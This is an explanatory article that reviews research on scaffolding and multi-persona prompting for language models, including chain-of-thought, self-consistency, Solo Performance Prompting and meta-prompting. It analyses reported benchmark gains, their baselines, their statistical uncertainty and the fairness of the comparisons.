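# Scaffolding and multi-persona prompting: how much they raise language model performance, and how the reported gains compare

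## What a scaffold is, and what its gains are measured against

A scaffold is the set of prompts and software that developers place around a language model to improve its output. It can be as small as one added sentence, or it can run the same model many times in different roles, such as a coordinator that splits up the task, experts that each work on a part, and perhaps a reviewer that checks the result. Assigning roles this way is called multi-persona prompting. Reported gains from these methods range from almost nothing to more than sixty percentage points on a single task, and researchers disagree about what produces them.

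The language model inside a scaffold takes in text and returns text. In *Meta-Prompting*, Suzgun and Kalai (2024) write it as a function LM: S → S, where S is the set of all finite strings. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because software pastes the earlier turns into each new input.

Everything outside that function belongs to the scaffold. The scaffold composes the input, including any role or instruction placed before the task, and sets how many times the model runs and when to stop. It also determines how much of the earlier output goes into the next input, which serves as the system's memory. It can supply tools as well. For example, if the model writes a Python program, which it cannot run itself, the scaffold can detect the program in the output, run it, and paste the result into the next input. The *International AI Safety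 Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A test score always measures a system, even when it is reported under the model's name alone.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it tools such as a command line, generating several candidate answers and choosing among them, using agent scaffolds, and having copies of the model criticise one another. A multi-persona scaffold is therefore one of several elicitation techniques, and its gains need to be compared with those of the others.

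Evaluators care about scaffolds because a weak one can make a model look less able than it is. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with better prompts, tools or scaffold. If a government institute tests a model with a bare prompt and finds that it cannot carry out a cyberattack, an attacker with a better scaffold may still get the attack done. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, at a level that matches what potential misusers could manage, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues more generally that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim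 about a testing configuration".

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvements as published techniques. For most of the techniques they surveyed, including scaffolding, the equivalent was more than a fivefold increase, and for some it was more than twentyfold. They ran no experiments of their own, so any errors in the original comparisons carry over to their estimates.

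Elicitation can also inflate scores. Someone who rewrites a prompt twenty times and keeps the version that scores best on the test questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. The guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union), recommends splitting the questions into a handful for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only.

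### The plain methods a scaffold has to beat

An arithmetic question from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) can illustrate all the baselines. Jamie can juggle 928 balls. Three quarters of them are golf balls, and seven eighths of the golf balls are blue. How many blue golf balls are there? Three quarters of 928 is 696, and seven eighths of 696 is 609.

Standard prompting gives the model only the question, with no examples, role, or advice on how to proceed. An older model would typically respond to a math problem with just a number, without showing any intermediate steps.

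Zero-shot chain-of-thought adds an instruction to reason step by step to a prompt that contains no worked examples (hence "zero-shot"). *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which runs the model twice. The first input is the juggling question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning (928 × 3/4 = 696, then 696 × 7/8 = 609). The second input is the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with 609. The instruction raised a 2022 OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, but made little difference on two easier arithmetic sets whose problems need only one calculation.

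The same results show how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for unstated intermediate steps, standard prompting scored 12.7% and step-by-step prompting 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asks for the final answer to "The answer is", standard prompting scored 54.3% and step-by-step prompting 52.3%. The 42-point gain became a 2-point loss, almost entirely because the baseline rose. The 12.7% is a poor measure of reasoning, since guessing would get about half of such questions right and the low score probably reflects answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

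Developers train today's reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so standard prompting already produces most of what the added sentence used to supply. A gain "over standard prompting" reported in 2023 therefore has a different baseline from one reported in 2026.

Self-consistency runs the step-by-step prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with 40 runs per question. The runs differ because the scaffold sets the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, above zero. Suppose five runs on the juggling question end in 609, 612, 609, 580 and 609. The vote counts only these final answers, not the reasoning behind them, so it returns 609. The method needs answers that a program can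 match exactly, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the conditions under which more runs help, as they do not always. If the runs are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is right more often than a single run. At 60% per run, a vote of three is right at least 64.8% of the time and a vote of five at least 68.3%. The correct answer can win even if only 30% of runs reach it, provided the wrong answers scatter over many values. But wrong answers can also coincide, as in the three outputs that *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* prints for the juggling question. One divides 696 by 8, multiplies by 7 and gets the correct answer, 609. The other two convert 7/8 to 0.875, make the same multiplication error and get 612, so a vote over the three returns 612. If a model gave 612 in 60% of runs and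 609 in the other 40%, a vote of three would be right 35.2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run.

The favourable case has been more common on benchmarks of this kind. Kojima and colleagues report results for all three methods with one model, Google's PaLM 540B, on the school mathematics set GSM8K: 12.5% with standard prompting, 43.0% with zero-shot chain-of-thought, and 70.1% when self-consistency was added. The model only generated more text, with no retraining, persona or tool. Beating 12.5% would therefore show little about a multi-persona scaffold that also generates a lot of text.

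Suzgun and Kalai test two further baselines, both forms of expert prompting, which puts one persona such as "Expert Mathematician" before the question. The static form uses the same persona for every question, while the dynamic form uses a new one written for each. They also include Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), in which one model voices several personas in a single continuous output. In their own method, meta-prompting, a coordinator writes instructions for fresh copies of the model that act as experts.

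### How to read a reported gain

Papers in this literature often write gains in percentage points as percentages. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, who also gave the model worked examples, self-consistency raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. That is a gain of 17.9 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 32% (17.9 / 56.5). Wang and colleagues write it as "+17.9%", and Suzgun and Kalai also use percentages to mean points. A table usually makes clear which is meant, but sometimes nothing does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the advantage of the best scaffolds on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, at "almost 40%" in late 2024. If the baseline were 40%, that could mean a score near 80% or one near 56%.

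Many headline figures are also averages over tasks. Suzgun and Kalai use a macro average, which is the mean of the task scores, so every task counts equally. Their test includes 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24, and 250 chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. Each puzzle therefore counts two and a half times as much as each chess position. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. Over the eight tasks in their test, meta-prompting with a Python interpreter beat standard prompting by between 0.4 and 64.0 points.

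Then there is luck in the choice of questions. Meta-prompting found the mating move in 57.2% of the 250 chess positions, that is, in 143 of them. Another 250 positions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. For items that are simply right or wrong, with a share p right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Here that gives

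√(0.572 × 0.428) / √250 ≈ 0.495 / 15.8 ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors either way, from 51% to 63%.

The difference between two such scores carries the error of both. Standard prompting solved 36.4% of the same positions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.4 points, so the gain of 20.8 points is far too large to be due to chance. A gain of 2 or 3 points on a set of this size could be due to chance. Comparing the two methods item by item might rule that out, since it usually reduces the error because both methods face the same hard questions.

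The 3 points measure uncertainty about how the system would do on the wider population of similar problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from accuracy on the fixed benchmark, for which the simple formula overstates the uncertainty. The uncertainty that remains on a fixed benchmark comes from variation between runs. This variation persists even at temperature zero, where Suzgun and Kalai found that GPT-4 still gave different responses to the same input.

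None of these calculations corrects for an unfair comparison. If one scaffold has a Python interpreter and the other does not, the difference in their scores mixes the effect of the scaffold's structure with the effect of the tool. Even careful studies have this problem. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions varied by 28 points across scaffolds when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. But the simplest scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some unknown part of the gap may come from the difference in tools.

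Comparisons should also account for the token budget, the amount of text a system may generate while it works. A vote over forty answers generates about forty times as much text as a single answer. A scaffold that calls its experts ten times should therefore be compared with a baseline given the same budget, such as a vote over as many plain runs as that budget allows. Evaluators may reasonably give each model whatever prompts and tools suit it if they want to know its best performance, but they must hold the tools and token budget fixed to find out whether a scaffold's roles are worth having.

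### Three explanations of a gain

A multi-persona scaffold may beat plain prompting because it divides the work into roles. A model may do better on a narrow job when given a matching persona, and a reviewer with a separate context, containing only what the coordinator sends it, may catch errors that the model instance that wrote the answer would repeat. If this explanation is right, the gain should remain when the baseline has the same tools and token budget, and removing the roles while keeping the rest of the scaffold should shrink it.

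The gains could instead come from extra computation and tools. On this explanation, the scaffold helps because it generates more text, tries more answers and perhaps runs code, and the personas add nothing. The PaLM figures give this explanation strong initial support, since they show that extra text alone can raise scores by tens of points. If it is right, a single model with the same interpreter and the same budget will close most of the gap.

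A third possibility is that the gain depends on how well the method fits the task. A coordinator may help when a job splits into independent parts or has answers that are easy to check, but each hand-over may hurt performance when the job is one long chain of dependent steps. If so, the same scaffold should help on some tasks and do harm on others at the same budget, and its average gain would depend largely on which tasks the researchers picked. This account is compatible with either of the other two, since roles or extra runs could each help on only some tasks. It is also the hardest of the three to test, because almost any pattern of results can be attributed to fit afterwards, so results support it only if the favourable tasks were named in advance.

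## The case for several personas in one conversation

Division into roles is the explanation that the inventors of multi-persona prompting had in mind. They set it out in 2023, and the argument starts from what a model learns in training. The training text comes from physicists, lawyers, music fans and schoolchildren alike, and the model can continue a text in the manner of any of them. A bare question doesn't settle whose answer should follow. If the prompt first names a physicist, the likeliest continuation is what a physicist would write, and knowledge that the bare question left unused may come out. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced SPP, compare a language model to a jack-of-all-trades and propose to get more out of it by having it play several specialists at once. (The lead author is not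 the Wang of the self-consistency paper.)

There was some evidence for the first half of this. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave a small open model multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and asked which answer it would choose "if you were" a given expert. The model did better as an expert in the matching field than as an expert in an unrelated one. In a gambling game, it also won more as a 20-year-old than as a 4-year-old. But these comparisons are between personas, so they don't show whether the right persona does better than none. A later review, *Principled Personas* (2025), lists the study among several that lacked a control without a persona.

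An early paper, *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), reported that giving the model a role beat both standard prompting and zero-shot chain-of-thought on most of twelve benchmarks. It suggested a competing explanation for the gain, that the role implicitly cues the model to reason step by step. If so, the gain comes from the extra reasoning rather than the role's expertise.

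### One expert, written for each question

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, turned the idea into an automatic procedure with two calls to the model. The first call produces the expert. Its input contains three sample questions, each with a hand-edited description of the ideal person to answer it, followed by the new question q. The model then writes a description e for q on the same pattern. The second call puts e in front of q and asks for the answer:

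e = LLM(three examples ⊕ q), then answer = LLM(e ⊕ q),

where ⊕ joins pieces of text. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph about a physicist who specialises in atomic structure. The paragraph also mentions that the nucleus contains protons and neutrons and that electrons orbit it in shells, so the "identity" already holds a good part of the answer. This makes it hard to tell a persona from a first draft.

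As a baseline, Xu and colleagues used a fixed description that tells the model to imagine being an expert in the relevant field and to answer as professionally as possible. Suzgun and Kalai later tested both this baseline (static expert prompting) and the method it was compared against (dynamic expert prompting).

Xu and colleagues measured the gains by preference rather than correctness. They drew 500 instructions from a general collection of 52,000 and had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with and without the expert description, in random order. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of cases and the plain one in 23%, and had no preference in the remaining 28.5%. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but answer length might explain at least part of it. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108. Answers with the fixed description averaged 109, so telling the model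 to be an expert did not by itself lengthen them. The judging prompt asked GPT-4 to consider the "level of details" along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a sign of thoroughness, which it may be, but a single overall score cannot separate a more correct answer from a fuller one. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) has its judge rate accuracy and depth of expertise separately.

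Tests that counted correct answers were less favourable. Over the eight tasks in Suzgun and Kalai's comparison, GPT-4 averaged 54.8% with standard prompting, 56.9% with a static expert and 54.6% with a dynamic one, so writing a new expert for every question did not help. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) found an average gain of 1% on five reasoning benchmarks, well within the range of chance. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got their best scores with roles from a fixed list rather than roles the models proposed.

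### Several personas in one output

ExpertPrompting supplies one expert, which is little help when a task draws on several fields. SPP has the model name as many personas as the task seems to need, and write out a conversation among them. It goes through five steps:

1. The model lists the participants. One is always "AI Assistant (you)", the leader. The others depend on the task and may include the audience as well as experts.
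2. Each participant says what it knows that bears on the task.
3. The leader drafts a solution.
4. The other participants criticise the draft.
5. The leader revises, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until nobody objects. The model then states the final answer.

All of this takes one call to the model, with no search tool, so the "participants" are passages of text under different names. When the model writes each passage, it has all the earlier text in its context, including the draft the passage is supposed to criticise and the remarks that led to that draft.

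Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a story that must combine the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, the Harry Potter films and the albums of the singer Jay Chou. The story must also include the last song on Chou's second album. With standard prompting, GPT-4 left out required information and got facts wrong. Under SPP, it listed a "Jay Chou Fan" among the participants, and in the second step this persona named the song, "An Jing" ("Silence"). The AI Assistant wrote a draft that used it. The Jay Chou Fan then checked that the story had the right song, the other personas commented on their own parts, and the assistant revised the draft.

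The prompt that produces this behaviour is long. It starts with a general instruction to identify participants and let them collaborate, followed by two complete worked conversations and then the actual task. In the first conversation, an AI Assistant and a Math Expert play the Game of 24 with the numbers 6, 12, 1 and 1. The assistant offers (12 / (1 + 1)) × 6, and the expert points out that this makes 36. The second attempt uses a 4, which isn't among the numbers, the third comes to 12, and the fourth, 6 × (1 + 1) + 12, is right. In the second conversation, the assistant, a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old child produce a seven-line poem about quantum computers. The child objects to the word "perplex" and gets a simpler version.

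### The results on GPT-4

Wang and colleagues tested SPP on three tasks. In Trivia Creative Writing, the model writes a short story on a given topic that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and a program counts how many correct answers appear. Story quality is not scored, because even people found it hard to say which method's stories were better. In the word game Codenames Collaborative, GPT-4 plays both roles. As the Spymaster it gives a one-word hint for certain target words, and as the Guesser it tries to pick those words out of a longer list. For "kick" and "rope", GPT-4 gave the hint "jump" with SPP and then found both words, while with chain-of-thought it gave "sport" and found one. In the logic grid puzzles, the model works out who lives in which house from a set of clues.

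| Task | Standard | Chain-of-thought | SPP | SPP's gain over standard | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia story, 5 questions | 74.6% | 67.1% | 79.9% | 5.3 points | 7.1% |
| Trivia story, 10 questions | 77.0% | 68.5% | 84.7% | 7.7 points | 10.0% |
| Codenames | 75.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% | 3.6 points | 4.8% |
| Logic grid puzzles | 57.7% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 10.6 points | 18.4% |

The paper's table reports relative gains, which look larger. The ten-question trivia result is the best supported of the four. It comes from 100 stories and 1,000 answers, and the gain is more than four times its standard error if the answers are treated as independent. The gains on the five-question stories and the logic puzzles are about twice their standard errors. Codenames had only 50 games, too few to establish a gain of 3.6 points without a game-by-game comparison. On the 200 logic puzzles, SPP beat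 chain-of-thought by 2.5 points, about half a standard error, so this result is not good evidence that several personas work better than a plain instruction to reason step by step.

The trivia scores matter more to the original argument because chain-of-thought lowered them. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own draft without personas, left them roughly unchanged (73.9% and 76.9%), although it used three model calls to SPP's one. So the gain on trivia doesn't come from just any planning or self-criticism.

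Each score in the table is an average of two runs, one with and one without a standard opening message telling GPT-4 that it is an AI assistant that helps people find information. The message changed how SPP compared with the other methods on Codenames and the logic puzzles. On Codenames, SPP scored 82.5% with the message and 75.5% without it, slightly below standard prompting's 76.3% without it. On the logic puzzles, chain-of-thought beat SPP with the message (69.5% to 66.3%) and lost without it (62.1% to 70.4%). SPP led both other methods in both settings only on the trivia stories.

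These gains are also over the standard prompting of 2023, a weaker baseline than today's. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* how far a gain can shrink when the model reasons unprompted. With its reasoning mode off, the most accurate model in their study gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting on a set of mathematics problems when the baseline prompt only asked for the final answer. The gain was 16.0 points when they began the baseline answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. This is a reason not to expect SPP's margins over GPT-4 to carry over to a current model.

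### Which part of the prompt does the work

Wang and colleagues also tested variants of SPP. The most relevant here, SPP-Fixed-Persona, allows only two participants, "AI Assistant" and "Expert", for every task. If specific roles bring out specific knowledge, this version should do worse than SPP, and on average it did. It scored 72.9% on the five-question stories, 75.9% on the ten-question ones, 64.3% on the logic puzzles and just 38.1% on Codenames. They concluded that specific personas chosen for each task are more effective than general ones.

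But the fixed-persona version often stopped partway through the conversation, as if waiting for a user to reply, and never gave an answer. With the opening message, this happened in 37 of 50 Codenames games and 18 of 100 five-question stories. Without the message, it happened in none of those stories, and fixed personas scored 79.6% against 79.8% for SPP. On the logic puzzles without the message, 15 of 200 runs broke off. If those runs scored zero, fixed personas got about 70.6% of the finished puzzles right, compared with SPP's score of 70.4%. The same correction leaves a gap of one or two points on the ten-question stories and a larger one on Codenames. Full SPP never broke off with GPT-4, so it was certainly the better prompt to use, but much of its advantage seems to come from finishing rather than from using specific personas, such as a Film Expert instead of an Expert.

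The SPP-Profile variant has the model describe each participant before the conversation starts, much as Xu and colleagues did in ExpertPrompting. It scored 79.1% and 83.0% on the two trivia tasks, 76.7% on Codenames and 64.8% on the logic puzzles, a little below plain SPP on all four. A bare name such as "Jay Chou Fan" was apparently enough, and the detailed descriptions added nothing here. Wang and colleagues also removed the poem from the prompt and kept only the Game of 24. Scores fell on all three tasks, but SPP still worked fairly well.

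The method did not help the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Asked for a Harry Potter story that included the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death and four other facts, Llama 2 listed relevant experts, on Harry Potter, music, history and medicine, and then stopped. Wang and colleagues call the ability to benefit from such collaboration emergent, meaning that it appears only in sufficiently capable models, and compare it to pretend play, which children begin at two or three. Three models are weak evidence that the ability is emergent. Llama 2's failure looks more like trouble following a long and unusual prompt, and Wang and colleagues say themselves that the method requires strong instruction-following.

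### The choice of tasks and baselines

The researchers invented one of the three tasks, Trivia Creative Writing, and adapted another, Codenames, from an existing benchmark. Only the logic puzzles were ready-made. It is legitimate to build a task to show what a method is for, but a gain on that task is little evidence of how often similar tasks arise elsewhere. The researchers also chose the trivia questions by running a small open model on a larger set and keeping the ones it got wrong. Every method was tested on the same hard questions, so this selection didn't directly favor any of them. However, the gain applies to questions of that difficulty, and easier ones would leave any method less room to improve.

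The number of questions per story matters more. When Wang and colleagues put only one question in each story, all the prompting methods did about equally well, and SPP did better only with five or more. This counts against the idea that the right role brings out the right knowledge, since a Jay Chou Fan should also help with a single question about Jay Chou. Another explanation fits at least as well. Under SPP the model writes down the answers before it starts the story, whereas with standard prompting it has to recall them while inventing a plot. The chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to make a plan, but not to answer the questions first. A baseline in which the model answers the questions and then writes the story, with no personas, would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one. Fixed and specific personas nearly tied on the five-question stories, which is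 what one would expect if most of the gain came from answering first.

The comparison was also uneven because SPP's prompt included two worked conversations as examples, while the standard and chain-of-thought prompts had none. Wang and colleagues call SPP zero-shot because these examples stay the same for every task and don't overlap with the test tasks, but a prompt with worked examples is not zero-shot in the usual sense. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing the model examples of careful checking, rather than from using several personas. When Suzgun and Kalai later ran SPP on their own tasks, its largest gain was on the Game of 24, which is also the game in SPP's first example.

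Two later papers report scores for SPP but almost certainly copied them from the original paper, so they don't independently confirm its results. *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *XAgents* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) both present larger multi-agent systems that beat SPP on its own trivia task, and XAgents also beats it on the other two tasks. In both papers, the trivia scores for standard prompting, chain-of-thought and SPP match the original ones to the decimal. New runs would be very unlikely to match so exactly, since Wang and colleagues got 75.6%, 74.4% and 73.1% when they repeated standard prompting three times on the five-question stories.

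Wang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far a persona improves a model's knowledge of a field, and that a model with a well-chosen persona can still get the answer wrong. They also suggested a design that needs more computing power, in which a leader picks several expert agents to form a "cabinet", so that the experts no longer have to share one stretch of text.

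## The case for a coordinator with separately prompted experts

In SPP, the critics read everything that led up to the draft they criticise, so they may go along with it. Suzgun and Kalai tried to prevent this with meta-prompting, published in January 2024, in which each expert gets its own call to the model and sees only what the coordinator sends it. They present it as a general-purpose method, with one prompt that should work for a chess problem or a sonnet without task-specific examples.

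The term "meta-prompting" has other meanings. OpenAI's developer guide *Meta Prompting* uses it to mean having a model write or improve prompts, and *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (2023) uses it for a different method.

### The loop

The scaffold is a loop around the function LM. In slightly simplified notation, x is the user's question, H is the history that the coordinator reads, and ⊕ joins text as before:

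```
 1  H ← t_init(x)
 2  repeat up to T times:
 3      y ← LM(H)
 4      if y contains instructions for an expert:
 5          p ← t_exp(instructions)
 6          z ← LM(p)
 7          H ← H ⊕ t_mid(z)
 8      else if y contains a final answer:
 9          return the answer
10      else:
11          H ← H ⊕ error message
```

Line 1 starts the history by putting the question into a template with opening instructions for the coordinator. Each pass through the loop begins at line 3, where the model generates an output y from the whole history. A simple text search then checks y for markers, which determine the next step.

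If y names an expert and gives instructions inside triple quotation marks, the scaffold extracts that passage, wraps it in an expert template (line 5) and sends it to the model as a new input (line 6). Line 6 doesn't include the history H, so the expert has a separate context. It receives no earlier drafts or other experts' opinions, and it receives the user's question only if the coordinator has copied it in. Line 7 adds the expert's reply z to the history, along with further instructions for the coordinator. The paper's diagram of a session shows that the coordinator's own output also stays in the history, but the printed algorithm omits that step.

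If y contains the final-answer marker but no call to an expert, the scaffold extracts the answer and stops. An output with neither is a formatting error, so line 11 adds an error message and the coordinator tries again. If the coordinator reaches the limit of T passes without an answer, the algorithm returns nothing.

The search returns only the first match, so when an output calls two experts, only the first one replies. The scaffold also checks for expert calls before answers, so it treats an output with both as a call.

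Experts never communicate directly, though the coordinator may copy one expert's text into its message to another. An expert doesn't have to be a language model. Suzgun and Kalai mention calculators and specially trained models as possibilities, but they tested only one addition, "Expert Python", which writes a program from the coordinator's description and runs it.

### The fixed instruction

The coordinator gets the same instruction on every task. The instruction tells the model that it is "Meta-Expert", a clever expert who can call on others such as an Expert Mathematician or Expert Essayist, and recommends Expert Python for computation. It shows the format of a call with an example in which the coordinator asks an Expert Mathematician for the distance between the points (−2, 5) and (3, 7). The coordinator may give its experts personas. It must call them one at a time and, because they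 have no memory, include every relevant detail in each call.

Much of the rest of the coordinator's instructions concerns checking. The coordinator must consult an expert before giving a final answer, and ideally two independent experts should produce or verify the solution. If anyone finds a mistake, a new expert should compare the competing solutions. The coordinator should aim to finish within 15 rounds and avoid repeating an identical question to an expert.

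The experts' independence is limited because they are copies of one model. Suzgun and Kalai set the temperature to 0, so two experts with identical instructions would usually give much the same reply, and any variety has to come from what the coordinator writes to them. A separate context can stop a reviewer from reading a flawed derivation and agreeing with it, but it can't remove an error that the model tends to make each time it works the problem, like the multiplication slip that two of the three answers to the juggling question shared.

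Suzgun and Kalai illustrate the procedure with a Game of 24 puzzle on the numbers 6, 11, 12 and 13. The coordinator first proposes experts in mathematics, problem-solving and Python. One expert offers a solution, a second finds that it is wrong, and the coordinator suggests writing a program instead. One programming expert writes the script, and another finds an error, corrects it and runs the script. A mathematics expert then checks the output, and the coordinator returns it as the final answer. One valid solution is (13 − 11) × 6 + 12 = 24.

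### The tasks and the comparison

Suzgun and Kalai's test had eight tasks. They wrote the sonnet task themselves and took the other seven from earlier work, including the Game of 24 from *Tree of Thoughts* (2023).

| Task | What the model has to do | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate-in-One | Find the move that gives checkmate | Exact match |
| Game of 24 | Make 24 from four numbers, using each once | Functionally correct |
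| Geometric Shapes | Name the shape that a line of SVG graphics code draws | Exact match |
| MGSM | Solve school mathematics problems in ten languages | Soft match |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | Evaluate a long arithmetic expression | Exact match |
| Python Programming Puzzles | Solve short puzzles written as Python code | Functionally correct |
| Sonnet Writing | Write a sonnet that rhymes ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and uses three given words | Functionally correct |
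| Word Sorting | Put a list of words in alphabetical order | Soft match |

Exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference answer. Soft match accepts any output that contains the correct answer, whatever else it contains. The functional rule accepts any answer that meets the constraints of the task, which suits puzzles with several solutions. For a sonnet, the constraints are the rhyme scheme and the three required words, so a dull poem can score as well as a good one.

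Suzgun and Kalai used gpt-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that can process about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, through Microsoft's Azure service. They limited each output to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, and set "top-p" to 0.95, which excludes the least likely next tokens. They compared seven conditions, and only the last had a Python interpreter. All scores are percentages.

| Task | Standard | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | SPP | Static expert | Dynamic expert | Meta-prompting, no Python | Meta-prompting with Python |
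|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate-in-One | 36.4 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 39.6 | 33.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 56.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| MGSM | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 84.0 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 83.2 | 78.8 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Python Programming Puzzles | 31.1 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 32.7 | 45.8 |
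| Sonnet Writing | 62.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Word Sorting | 80.4 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 84.0 | 99.6 |
| Average | 54.8 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

Suzgun and Kalai report that meta-prompting with Python beat standard prompting by 17.1 points, dynamic expert prompting by 17.3 and SPP by 15.2, but the averages in their table put the first two margins at 18.1 and 18.3. Meta-prompting with Python had the best or joint best score on five tasks. Zero-shot chain-of-thought beat it by 10 points on Geometric Shapes, and SPP scored slightly higher on arithmetic and MGSM.

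### Why it might work

One of the five reasons Suzgun and Kalai give for the gains is that the coordinator breaks a problem into parts without being told how. On MGSM, GPT-4 typically had one expert translate the problem into English, another solve it and a third check the solution. Earlier researchers had explicitly prompted models to translate first. Suzgun and Kalai report gains of 4–6 points in Bengali and Telugu, the languages with the lowest baselines. But the average across all languages rose by only 0.4 points with Python and 1.0 without, so dividing the work did little where GPT-4 could already read the question well.

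Of the reasons Suzgun and Kalai give, "fresh eyes" bears most directly on separate contexts. Language models tend to stick to their own earlier mistakes, which Suzgun and Kalai compare to anchoring and confirmation bias in people. A separately prompted expert doesn't see the earlier work, so those mistakes can't bias it. They call this a crucial difference from SPP, so SPP is the natural comparison, provided that the interpreter is left out.

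Without Python, meta-prompting beat SPP by 40 points on chess. SPP led by 6.8 points on arithmetic and 14 on the Game of 24, and the two were within 5 points of each other on five other tasks. Suzgun and Kalai use the Game of 24 to illustrate "fresh eyes", but meta-prompting without Python scored 11.0% on it, the same as a single instruction to reason step by step.

Even the chess gap is hard to interpret. SPP did much worse there than standard prompting, so it seems to have hurt GPT-4's chess and is a poor baseline. The static expert is a better baseline, and meta-prompting beat it by 17.6 points without using code.

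That gain may come as much from the third reason, verification. In the chess runs, the coordinator usually asked an Expert Chess Player for a move and then had an Expert Chess Analyst check it. None of the seven conditions has the analyst read the whole history, so the results can't separate the benefit of a second look from the benefit of a fresh context.

The coordinator handled sonnets similarly, with an Expert Poet to write the poem and a reviewer to check it. The evidence for verification is weaker here. Meta-prompting without Python scored 77.6%, against 74.0% for a single expert with no reviewer. The sonnet scores are all multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests 250 poems per method. With that many, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.6-point difference.

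Suzgun and Kalai also appeal to the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group's combined judgement often beats that of its individual members. This works when the members make different mistakes. Copies of GPT-4 under different job titles may make too many of the same mistakes, and the coordinator doesn't take a vote.

The last reason is code execution, for which the evidence is much stronger. Adding the interpreter to meta-prompting raised the score by 56.0 points on the Game of 24, 15.6 on Word Sorting and 13.1 on the Python puzzles. The interpreter helps in the Game of 24 because a program can quickly try every possible expression, while a model working in prose has to guess which few are worth trying. There are at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions, since four numbers have 24 orders, the three gaps between them can hold 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of operations, and there are 5 ways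 to place the brackets.

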